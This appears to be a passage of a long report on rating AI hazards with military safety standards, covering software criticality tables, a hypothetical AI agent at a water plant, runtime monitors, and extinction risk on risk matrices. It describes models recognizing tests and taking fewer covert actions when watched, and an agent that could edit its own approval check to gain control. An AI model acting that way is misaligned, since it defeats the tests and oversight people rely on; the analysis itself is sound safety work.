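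BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the project team when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly. The head of the project team was responsible for airworthiness but had handed the task to a subordinate, and neither checked the work adequately.

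The Nimrod's fire hazard was in the records. An earlier Air Force inquiry had noted that the safety case treated fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet was having about 40 a year. With a realistic leak rate, the hazard could not have looked tolerable, and the test of reasonable practicability would have pointed to expensive modifications.

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganization, during which the ministry's leaders paid more attention to financial targets than to airworthiness. He recommended a strong, independent regulator and much shorter safety cases. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft was safe.

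### Duty holders

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, which introduced *duty holders*, who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they control. The most junior duty holder is normally the commander of an air station, the next is a senior commander, and the most senior is the head of the service. Duty holders must make sure each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If it isn't, they must stop the flying or refer the risk upward.

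In the United States, the officials who buy equipment accept its risks, whereas duty holders command the people who use it. A station commander is close to the crews and can ground aircraft the same day, but can't redesign an aircraft and depends on the project team and the manufacturer for information. A duty holder who received the Nimrod safety case as it stood in 2005 would have read that the risk was tolerable.

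### Would a more senior signature have helped?

Senior people approved several of these risks. NASA headquarters signed the O-ring waiver, and the House committee found that the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A more senior official who receives the same wrong rating has little reason to decide differently. Officials above the ones who approved these risks might never have looked at them, because organizations also take a low rating to mean that a problem doesn't need senior attention.

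Some information was missing because people did not report it, and some because nobody had produced it. Mulloy knew about the launch constraint, and BAE Systems knew how many hazards it had left open, so a strict duty to report would have helped their superiors. But nobody at Boeing had simulated repeated activations of MCAS with all the alarms sounding, so there was no result to report.

Seniority may even make schedule pressure worse, because the people at the top of an organization promise launch and delivery dates and answer for missing them. NASA's technical authorities and Britain's military aviation regulator are useful mainly because they aren't responsible for meeting schedules.

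In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in critical software, also trace all the failures behind modern aircraft accidents to safety requirements that did not deal with the real hazards. They cite the 737 MAX as an extreme example, and write that no accident came from failing to check that a system met its specification. They expect adequate requirements to be especially hard to write for general-purpose AI models, because the developer often does not know where customers will use the model or what they will connect to it.

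These cases can't show how often sign-off works. They are famous because people died, and inquiries rarely study the risks that officials refused or the waivers that did no harm. The shuttle returned safely from 133 of its 135 flights with thousands of waivers in force, and most of those waivers never contributed to an accident. Investigators also know which warning mattered, whereas managers at the time had to pick it out from many others. To measure how well sign-off works, someone would have to compare what officials expected with what happened across a random sample of accepted risks.

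## How is a system rated when its failure rate cannot be estimated?

To use the risk matrix, analysts must judge how likely a mishap is. For software, the Department of Defense says the probability of a single function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers can measure how quickly a metal bracket wears out from data on thousands of similar brackets, but software does not wear out. A software flaw is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure only when particular inputs trigger it. Most programs are also written for one particular use, so one program's failure record is of little help in predicting another's.

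The standard rates software by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. That rating determines how much analysis and testing the program must do.

### Degree of control instead of probability

Analysts first put each software function into one of five *software control categories*.

| Category | What the software does | What could prevent a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | No planned way to detect the problem and step in |
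| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | Independent safety mechanisms, or the operator, with enough time to respond |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety-related information | No action by the operator is necessary |
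| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | Not applicable |

They then combine the category with the severity of the worst mishap to find the *software criticality index*, which runs from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
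| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, the amount of analysis and testing the software must receive. It also sets the risk level the program must record if it leaves any of that work undone.

| Index | What the program must analyze | Safety-specific testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
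|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Required | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

The Department states that the criticality table is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like the risk matrix. A program's engineers first study the software by completing the tasks, then use the results to judge how much it adds to the system's risk. An official then accepts that risk in the usual way.

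If the tasks are incomplete, the program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment at the level in the last column. For index 1 that level is High, and only the most senior acquisition officials can accept a High risk, with the users' concurrence. A manager who has not examined the most dangerous software must therefore take the risk to those officials. Under the ordinary matrix, an analyst who cannot imagine how a deadly mishap would happen may rate it Improbable, and the program manager can then accept the risk.

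### An AI agent at a water plant

Suppose a town lets an AI agent run its water treatment plant. The agent reads the sensors, decides how much of each chemical to add, and opens the valves without asking anyone. An overdose could kill people, so the worst outcome is Catastrophic. If nothing else could stop the overdose before it reached people's homes, the agent is in the Autonomous category and its index is 1. The town would have to analyze the agent's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

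Safeguards change the rating less than one might expect:

| Arrangement | Category | Index | Task that is no longer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | 1 | 1 | None |
| A separate device can shut the valves in time | 2 | 1 | None |
| An operator confirms each dose, and several independent devices guard against each known hazard | 3 | 2 | Code analysis |
| The agent only gives operators background information | 4 | 3 | Design and code analysis |

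The index stays at 1 even though the shutoff device could prevent most overdoses. The town would still consider the device when it later judges the risk, but it would have to study the agent as closely as if the device weren't there.

To be in category 3, the agent needs redundant, independent safeguards as well as human approval. The safeguards are needed because people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) note in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy. Supervisors come to depend on the automation, grow tired of alarms and lose their skills through lack of practice. An operator who has approved 500 correct doses may not look closely at the next one. A monitor must also react before the harm is done, so the 30-minute monitor that Carlucci and colleagues described would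 not make a faster agent semi-autonomous.

The categories fit some AI agents badly. They describe software that commands hardware or informs decisions, while an agent at an AI company may mostly write other software. If the water plant's agent could edit the program that requires the operator's confirmation, it could move itself from category 3 to category 1. An analyst would have to rate the agent by the control it could acquire as well as the control it already has.

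### Which tasks work on a neural network?

A *neural network* is a model whose behavior depends on numerical parameters, which developers set by training the model on examples. Large language models can have billions of parameters. Engineers can apply all the required tasks to the ordinary software around a network, but most of those tasks have no accepted equivalent for the network itself.

| Task | The surrounding system | The network itself |
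|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Engineers can check limits on doses, permissions and response times | No complete specification of correct behavior |
| Architecture analysis | They can trace which parts can command which others | They know the arrangement of layers, but it does not reveal what the network will do |
| Design analysis | They can check how each part should work | No accepted equivalent |
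| Code analysis | They can read the code | No accepted equivalent, because the behavior comes from the parameters |
| Safety-specific testing | Established methods exist | They can run tests, but have no accepted way to show that they have run enough |

The missing specification affects every later task. Kroll and Berzins explain that engineers normally verify a program by comparing what it does with a description of what it should do. The developers of a learned model describe the desired behavior only indirectly, through the training data and the training goal, so Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone could verify the model against. They see some promise in defining boundaries within which any learned behavior would be safe. The town could do this by fixing a maximum dose. But even a proven boundary depends on assumptions about the outside world that are hard to validate and may stop being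 true.

Reading a system's code does not reveal the rules it has learned from data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, because its vision component learned to recognize the color instead of the stop sign. A reviewer could read every line of the vehicle's code without finding that rule, because no programmer wrote it.

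Engineers can sometimes use *formal methods*, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes their use on machine learning as still largely a research area. Better tools for finding proofs would help only partly, because someone would still have to state precisely what safe behavior is.

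On a strict reading of the standard, the town could not finish the tasks for index 1 and would have to record the agent's contribution to risk as High. A program under pressure could avoid that result by reviewing the code that runs the network and declaring the analysis complete, or by asking for approval of an alternative table with easier tasks. Neither step would provide much evidence about what the agent will do.

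### US defense guidance on machine learning

In its February 2025 guide for testers, the Department of Defense concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter a model's output, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. Developers also change their models often, so test results from one version are hard to apply to the next. For safety engineering, the guide refers readers to MIL-STD-882E, whose software tasks assume that engineers have a design and code they can analyze.

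In its September 2025 guide to autonomous military systems, the Department of Defense estimates that a system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, tests show only how it performed at the time. The department also warns developers against fly-fix-fly, the practice that system safety was invented to replace, and against adding safety monitors late in development.

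Both guides recommend *runtime assurance*, in which an overseer watches a capable but unpredictable model and switches to a simpler, trusted component when it detects danger. The water plant could keep a conventional controller that adds a fixed dose, with an overseer that hands control to it whenever the agent orders too much. This is an engineered feature in the design order of precedence. Testers have to check the simple controller, the overseer and the connections between them, so the new system is also difficult to test. If the overseer is a person, testers also have to check whether that person stays effective when tired, overworked or bored.

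Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also warns that AI may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify, particularly where engineers have to verify detailed requirements. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means protection provided by the design of the surrounding system.

These guides are advisory. The Department of Defense (2024) has also issued a manual, effective December 9, 2024, that assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But the safety rules have changed more slowly. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a more detailed guide to the software tasks, predates the wide use of large language models.

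In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024), who works on aviation safety at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, judged that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. Mutuel's office expected requests to approve systems up to the point where an AI makes decisions that a person can override. It had begun rewriting its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control categories and levels of rigor. Mutuel's safety concerns include whether the models used in training are independent of those used in testing. Mutuel also listed AI as a planned subject for revision F of the military standard. DeLuca and Vega expected the Air Force to prepare any revision in increments, with a revision G to follow, so AI could be covered in stages.

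### Models that recognize a test

Even if developers could run enough tests, a misaligned model might behave differently in tests than in real use. A program has to verify that each safeguard works, and tests can support a low failure rate when failures are random. For example, if a valve passes 3,000 trials without sticking, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it sticks less than about once in 1,000 uses. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. This works because a valve behaves the same way in a trial as in real use under the same conditions.

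A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Suppose it recognizes a share *r* of its *n* tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the remaining tests are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). The table shows this limit after 3,000 tests without a failure.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Informative tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
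|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90 percent | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99 percent | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Developers do not know the value of *r*, so they cannot tell which row applies to their model, and they cannot find out by running more tests of the same kind.

There is direct evidence that models can recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

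Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in models that the researchers had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent after this training. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

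This does not prove that the models were hiding harmful aims, since they might only have learned to take extra care in situations that resemble a test. In either case, the measured failure rate may be lower than the rate in real use, so the reason matters little for rating the hazard.

Developers can make tests more realistic, and they can monitor how a model behaves once people are using it. Monitoring gives better evidence but comes too late for the military process, in which an official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. A limited release with strong safeguards would be a compromise. An official could accept the risk of that release alone, as the military does for a single test, and use the results in the next decision. However, a model that behaves well when its opportunities are limited might behave differently when it has more.

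### Asking which commands would be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson's team used on the Black Hawk helicopter, does not use failure rates. Carlucci and colleagues chose it for loss of control after considering numerical methods. Analysts can estimate the risk of some cyberattacks by assigning a probability to each step of an attack, because they have a standard catalog of attack steps and decades of reports. Carlucci and colleagues found no agreed list of steps for loss of control, and they judged that tests of what models tend to do were too immature to provide the probabilities.

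An STPA analysis has four stages. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause that to happen. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four ways in which a command can be unsafe. At the water plant, analysts might apply them to the operator's command to shut the chemical valves:

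| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator leaves the valves open during an overdose |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The operator shuts the valves although the dose is correct, and untreated water reaches the town |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator shuts the valves after the overdose has left the plant |
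| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The operator reopens the valves before the fault has been fixed |

In the last stage, the analysts might discover that the operator learns about doses only from the agent's reports. A wrong report could then cause both the overdose and the operator's failure to stop it. The analysts would recommend a separate sensor, without having to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. They would recommend this whether the wrong report came from a broken instrument, a misunderstanding or an aim that nobody intended. The method is therefore well suited to misalignment, where the cause may be invisible.

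Mylius tested STPA on a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In their safety frameworks, AI companies mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius examined four unsafe commands in detail, including a shutdown that comes too late, and concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

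Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They applied one of these, which checks a written plan for missing controls, to a composite of AI developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents described monitoring and access controls fairly fully, but did not name who had the authority to pause or restrict a system. They named someone who could expand a model's use but no one who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles without publishing the fact, but outsiders cannot check this from the documents.

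One hazard in their STPA analysis was that safeguards might not match a model's actual capabilities. A company could install suitable safeguards for one model and keep them unchanged for a more capable successor. Using the third method, which studies how everyday work varies, they also identified the possibility that safeguards weaken gradually through ordinary practice, without any single control failing.

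Both studies were paper exercises. They found plausible weaknesses, but nobody has shown how many accidents correcting them would prevent. The Army has some practical experience with STPA. Mutuel reports that an analysis of planned aircraft and the systems around them identified missing connections and produced new test cases, but calls such methods "an avenue but not a complete solution". The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems, but cautions that the quality of the results can vary widely with the analysts' skill.

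Analysts also have to think of the unsafe commands themselves. A capable misaligned agent might find a course of action they never listed, and the finished analysis would not show that it was missing. STPA does not produce a risk level either, so an official who must accept a risk as High or Medium would still need a way to turn a list of causes into a rating, such as Leveson's proposal to score the strength of the controls.

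### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main ways that efforts to assure people that AI is safe might fail: developers might address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public. To find the weak points, they divide the process that engineers use for equipment such as aircraft flight controls into eight steps and compare these efforts with it.

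| Steps | What engineers do | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Describe the surroundings, say what the system must do, find the hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards | The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know how customers will use it |
| 6–7 | Specify how the system works and verify that the finished product meets the safety requirements | Nobody understands in detail how a learned model works |
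| 8 | Argue from the evidence that the system is safe | The argument depends on all the earlier steps |

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a research program that aims to prove limits on an AI system's behavior, using a model of the world, a formal definition of safety and a tool that checks one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby say it covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out, or at least does not spell out, the search for hazards and the check that the safety requirements cover them, which they consider among the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

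Bloomfield and Rushby are more critical of ordinary practice. Developers cannot follow a model's workings, so they have to test it from the outside, which gives "very low confidence". They then often respond to problems by adjusting the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. In their view, more effort of the same kind will not be enough, because critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday levels, and engineers use different methods to reach it.

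They favor a guard, a separate and much simpler component that checks the system while it runs. A guard can work without a complete model of the system it protects. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Engineers can also add a second system that works differently from the first and compare the results. This probably makes accidents less likely, but how much less likely is hard to estimate, because both systems may fail for the same reason.

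Guards work best when checking an output is easier than producing it. At the water plant, a simple device can compare each dose with a safe maximum. A safe range is much harder to define for an agent that writes software or designs experiments, because harmful work may look like useful work on any simple measurement. The guard would then need to assess the content of the work, and if the guard were another learned model, engineers would have the same trouble verifying it.

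Bloomfield and Rushby also question the attention that governments and companies give to existential risks. They want developers to examine representative uses as well as the worst imaginable ones, partly because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people experience it. Someone mainly worried about human extinction could reply that society can usually recover from small harms and correct their causes. But both concerns require some of the same work, because a developer who has never completed all eight steps for a modest application has little basis for claiming to have completed them for the most dangerous one.

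## Where would catastrophic misalignment fall in the risk matrix?

For a misaligned AI system, severity is easier to rate than probability. Any mishap that could kill someone is rated Catastrophic, whether it would kill one person or all eight billion. To rate probability, analysts have to decide what they are measuring and then find evidence for a number.

### One death and eight billion deaths

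Suppose analysts use the standard's example bands to rate two hazards, one that could kill a single mechanic and one that could end humanity.

| | One death | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Severity category | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Probability level | Remote | Improbable |
| Risk level | Serious | Medium |
| Who accepts the risk | An official at the level of program executive officer | The program manager |
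| Must the user representative concur? | Yes | No |
| Expected deaths | 0.00001 | 800 |

The extinction hazard is 80 million times worse in expected deaths, yet a lower-ranking official can accept it without asking the users. This is an extreme case of the reversal Cox described.

Smaller accidents can also hide the risk of extinction. Suppose a factory's AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one worker and a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping control and causing human extinction. Analysts would rate the hazard High because of the danger to the worker. If engineers then added guards that cut the chance of the worker's death to 1 in 2 million, the rating would drop to Medium, although extinction would be as likely as before.

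### Adding categories above Catastrophic

The standard's financial thresholds rise tenfold from one severity category to the next. If deaths were graded the same way, the current top category would cover one to nine deaths. Nine more categories would be needed to reach one billion to ten billion deaths, and a tenth, to separate extinction from disasters that some people survive, would bring the total from four categories to fourteen.

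Department of Defense rules require a program that tailors its matrix to derive the new version from the standard's tables. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a bulletin on whether aircraft are safe to fly, tailors the matrix in this way. Its engineers normally measure probability per flight hour or per flight, and they use narrower probability bands. A death with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour is therefore High instead of Serious. The Air Force kept the severity categories, so extinction at 1 in 10 million would still be Medium.

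A new severity category would achieve little unless other parts of the system changed too:

- **Probability levels.** Improbable covers everything below one in a million. A single death at one in a million has the same expected deaths as extinction at 1 in 8 quadrillion, so the scale would need about ten more levels to compare them.
- **The matrix.** Someone would have to assign a risk level to every new combination, and might need a level above High.
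- **The accepting official.** A program cannot add a more senior official by redrawing its own matrix, because a separate Department instruction assigns the officials.

A simpler rule would send every extinction hazard to the most senior official, however unlikely it seemed. The Air Force already singles out one type of hazard by requiring engineers to coordinate assessments of nuclear weapon risks with a specialist safety group. But that requirement is part of the procedure for Serious and High risks. An extinction hazard rated Medium would miss a similar review unless the review was required before anyone estimated the hazard's probability.

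The Air Force also tells engineers to calculate *projected losses*, the expected cost of a hazard over a future period. A similar calculation would show the 800 expected deaths in the example. But it would not change the risk level, and when a risk is Medium, engineers need only record the hazard and the reasons for its rating.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a new scale instead of extending the military one. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and space industries, analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to a disaster and estimate how likely each chain is. Their scale for AI has six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The ratio between levels grows because harm from AI may cascade through society.

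Assessors combine severity with likelihood to get a risk level from 0 to 9. Extinction at 1 in 10 million scores 6, while one death at 1 in 100,000 scores no more than 1. The new table therefore ranks the two hazards correctly. Extinction still shares a severity level with a disaster that kills 500 million people, but the largest harm in that level is only about 16 times the smallest.

The likelihood scale has a gap at the bottom, where one level ends at 1 in 100 million and the next begins at 1 in a trillion. Extinction scores 6 just above the gap and 0 below it. No level covers a 1 in a billion chance of extinction, which means eight expected deaths.

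### What would the probability measure?

For AI, the unit of exposure could be a day of one model's use, a model's whole service life, or a year of the entire industry's work.

The choice can change the rating, as it did for the army truck. As an invented example, suppose the industry releases 500 equally dangerous models over 20 years, each in service for two years, and the total chance of extinction is 5 percent.

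| Unit of exposure | Chance of extinction | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| One model for one day | About 1 in 7 million | Medium |
| One model for its service life | About 1 in 10,000 | Serious |
| The whole industry for one year | About 1 in 400 | High |
| The whole industry for 20 years | 1 in 20 | High |

The danger is the same in every row. If every company rated each of its models per day, each company's program manager could accept the risk, even though the companies together ran a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. The standard makes each program responsible for its own system, so no program manager would have to rate the industry's total risk.

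An average across models could also understate the danger of the newest one, because the most capable models might account for nearly all of the risk.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limiting such an estimate to 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning but could leave out harms that take longer, such as the development of a biological weapon. The estimate may need to include harm anywhere in the world because companies offer their models globally. They also warn against letting each company count its competitors' expected recklessness as background risk, since every company could then excuse its own recklessness.

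Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors choose what period an estimate covers, such as one year or five, and whether it applies to a single version of a model or a whole product line. Assessors must state both choices, so readers can at least tell whether two companies' figures are comparable.

The US Air Force requires two calculations for ejection seats and other emergency equipment, one per use and one per flight hour, and uses the higher result. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to get a low rating by choosing a short period. Someone would still have to list the units that developers must use.

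### An event that can happen only once

Without suitable data, analysts must use the verbal definitions of the probability levels, which work badly for extinction. For a fleet, the three highest levels all describe a mishap that happens more than once. Humanity can become extinct only once, so none of the three can apply. The highest remaining level is Remote, defined as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur". On a literal reading, an analyst who thought a fleet of AI systems had a 90 percent chance of ending humanity could rate the risk no higher than Serious.

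The numerical bands avoid this problem because a one-time event can have a probability of 5 percent. But a 5 percent chance of extinction is a measure of how strongly someone expects an event that has never occurred, whereas a failure rate of one per 1,000 flights is a predicted frequency that can be checked with more flights. Years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence against the 5 percent estimate if the systems in use during those years were not capable of causing one.

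### Extinction on a refinery's risk matrix

In December 2025, a former reliability engineer at the oil company ExxonMobil described how AI research would look on the kind of risk matrix refineries use. The essay, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, gives the engineer's own opinions, but it is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI.

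A refinery usually estimates risks per year and rounds them to the nearest factor of ten. Managers may tolerate a risk in the matrix's orange zone while they arrange repairs, but they may shut down the whole plant over a red one that they can't reduce. The engineer estimates, very roughly, that the highest risk such companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. An average American has about the same chance of dying in a car crash each year.

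The engineer then chose human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI research. The engineer took its likelihood from the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question's wording. The result did not fit on the ordinary matrix, so the engineer used a larger one. In the military standard's example bands, 5 percent is Probable and 10 percent is Frequent, and a Catastrophic hazard is High risk at either level.

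The engineer lists several reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure is the total risk from a whole field, while a refinery's matrix shows the annual risk of particular equipment. The exercise also leaves out the benefits of well-aligned AI and any future lives that AI might improve or prevent.

The difference in time periods affects the rating. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 per year, which would be Serious instead of High in the military matrix. That annual risk of everyone dying is still five times the refinery's limit for a single death.

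The engineer argues that the exact estimate matters little because it could be wrong by several factors of ten and still be alarming. Even 5 percent is about 10,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten or a hundred, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. Together, these measures would lower the survey range to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. Under the military matrix, that risk would still be Serious, or High at the upper end.

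### Expert opinion is not failure data

The main objection to this exercise is that the survey measured opinions. A refinery can estimate how often a valve will stick by counting how often valves have stuck before, but there is no comparable record for superintelligent machines. Surveying ten times as many experts would give a more precise estimate of expert opinion, but the experts might all share the same mistake.

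Estimates also vary widely. The engineer considers extinction extremely likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) said that people often thought existential risk from AI improbable, and cited some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century. The paper's category is broader than extinction because it includes anything that permanently limits humanity's potential. According to the MIRI essay, several heads of leading AI companies have stated or implied chances far above Compton's limit of three in a million.

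A skeptic who finds the arguments about superintelligence unconvincing could reject the exercise at the outset, on the grounds that extinction isn't a credible outcome. Engineers rate the worst *credible* outcome, and in the essay's example, a reactor explosion at a plant is credible but a meteor strike isn't. If analysts excluded extinction, the severity category would stay the same under the military standard as long as the system could plausibly kill one person, but the probability would change because they would be estimating the likelihood of different deaths.

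Defenders of rough estimates can reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the decision. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies already decide how much risk to accept, even if only implicitly, whenever they develop or release a model. An explicit estimate at least lets others challenge the reasoning. That is a good reason to write the estimate down, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate enough to determine which official signs.

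### Proposals for numerical limits

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and severe a harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues compare it with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. For example, a company might add safeguards once a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Companies can test for this ability more reliably than they can estimate how many people it might kill.

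Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies:

1. define the level of risk they consider acceptable;
2. use that level to help decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards;
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

They advise letting risk thresholds "inform, but not determine" these decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. If an estimate crossed a threshold, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds because the public bears the risk.

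A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the figures, or that companies could ask different experts to estimate different steps toward a disaster, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

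Existing limits give little guidance on what the number should be. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

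Extending these limits to human extinction, which none of them was meant to cover, shows what similar standards would require. The first three rows below hold expected deaths constant.

| Existing limit | Equivalent limit for eight billion deaths, per year |
|---|---|
| Refinery: 1 in 10,000 for one death | About 1 in 80 trillion |
| Loosest for 1,000 deaths: 1 in a million | About 1 in 8 trillion |
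| Strictest for 1,000 deaths: 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 800 quadrillion |
| Dutch nuclear rule | About 1 in 64 sextillion |

No test or survey could confirm probabilities this small for a new technology. So in practice, such a limit would forbid any system that could conceivably cause extinction, unless its developers could show from its design that it lacked the means to do so.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level of reliability is enough for an existential risk, because society cannot tolerate even one such failure. They measure progress in *nines of reliability*. A system that avoids disaster 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that avoids it 99.9 percent of the time has three. In a simple model with constant yearly risk, each extra nine makes civilization last ten times longer on average.

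That is a strong reason to keep reducing the risk after it has fallen below some threshold. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also accept that real systems can never reach zero risk, so a regulator who adopted their view would still need another rule for deciding when a developer may go ahead.

### Would the rating survive a hundredfold error?

Assessors can easily misjudge the probability of a disaster by a factor of a hundred. Wisakanto and colleagues have them break the disaster into steps, such as a model having a dangerous capability, someone misusing it, and the misuse causing harm. The assessors then estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates. If they multiplied three estimates that were each five times too high, the result would be 125 times too high.

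The table shows what errors of that size would do on the military matrix, using the standard's example bands.

| Estimated chance of extinction | If the true chance is 100 times lower | If the estimate is right | If the true chance is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | Serious | High | High (capped at certainty) |
| 1 in 10,000 | Serious | Serious | High |
| 1 in 100,000 | Medium | Serious | High |
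| 1 in 10 million | Medium | Medium | Serious |
| 1 in a billion | Medium | Medium | Medium |

At an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the uncertainty covers all three levels, so the decision could belong to a program manager, a program executive officer or one of the Department's most senior acquisition officials. Any Serious rating would change if the estimate were off by a factor of 100 in at least one direction, because the range between those two errors spans a factor of 10,000, while the Remote band covers only a factor of 1,000.

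An estimate at the low end of the expert survey gives a rating that is less sensitive to error. The estimate would have to be more than 50,000 times too high before a program manager could accept the risk. But a skeptic who started at 1 in 10 million, which is 500,000 times lower, would rate the risk Medium. The choice of whose estimate to use could therefore matter more than any error in the calculations.

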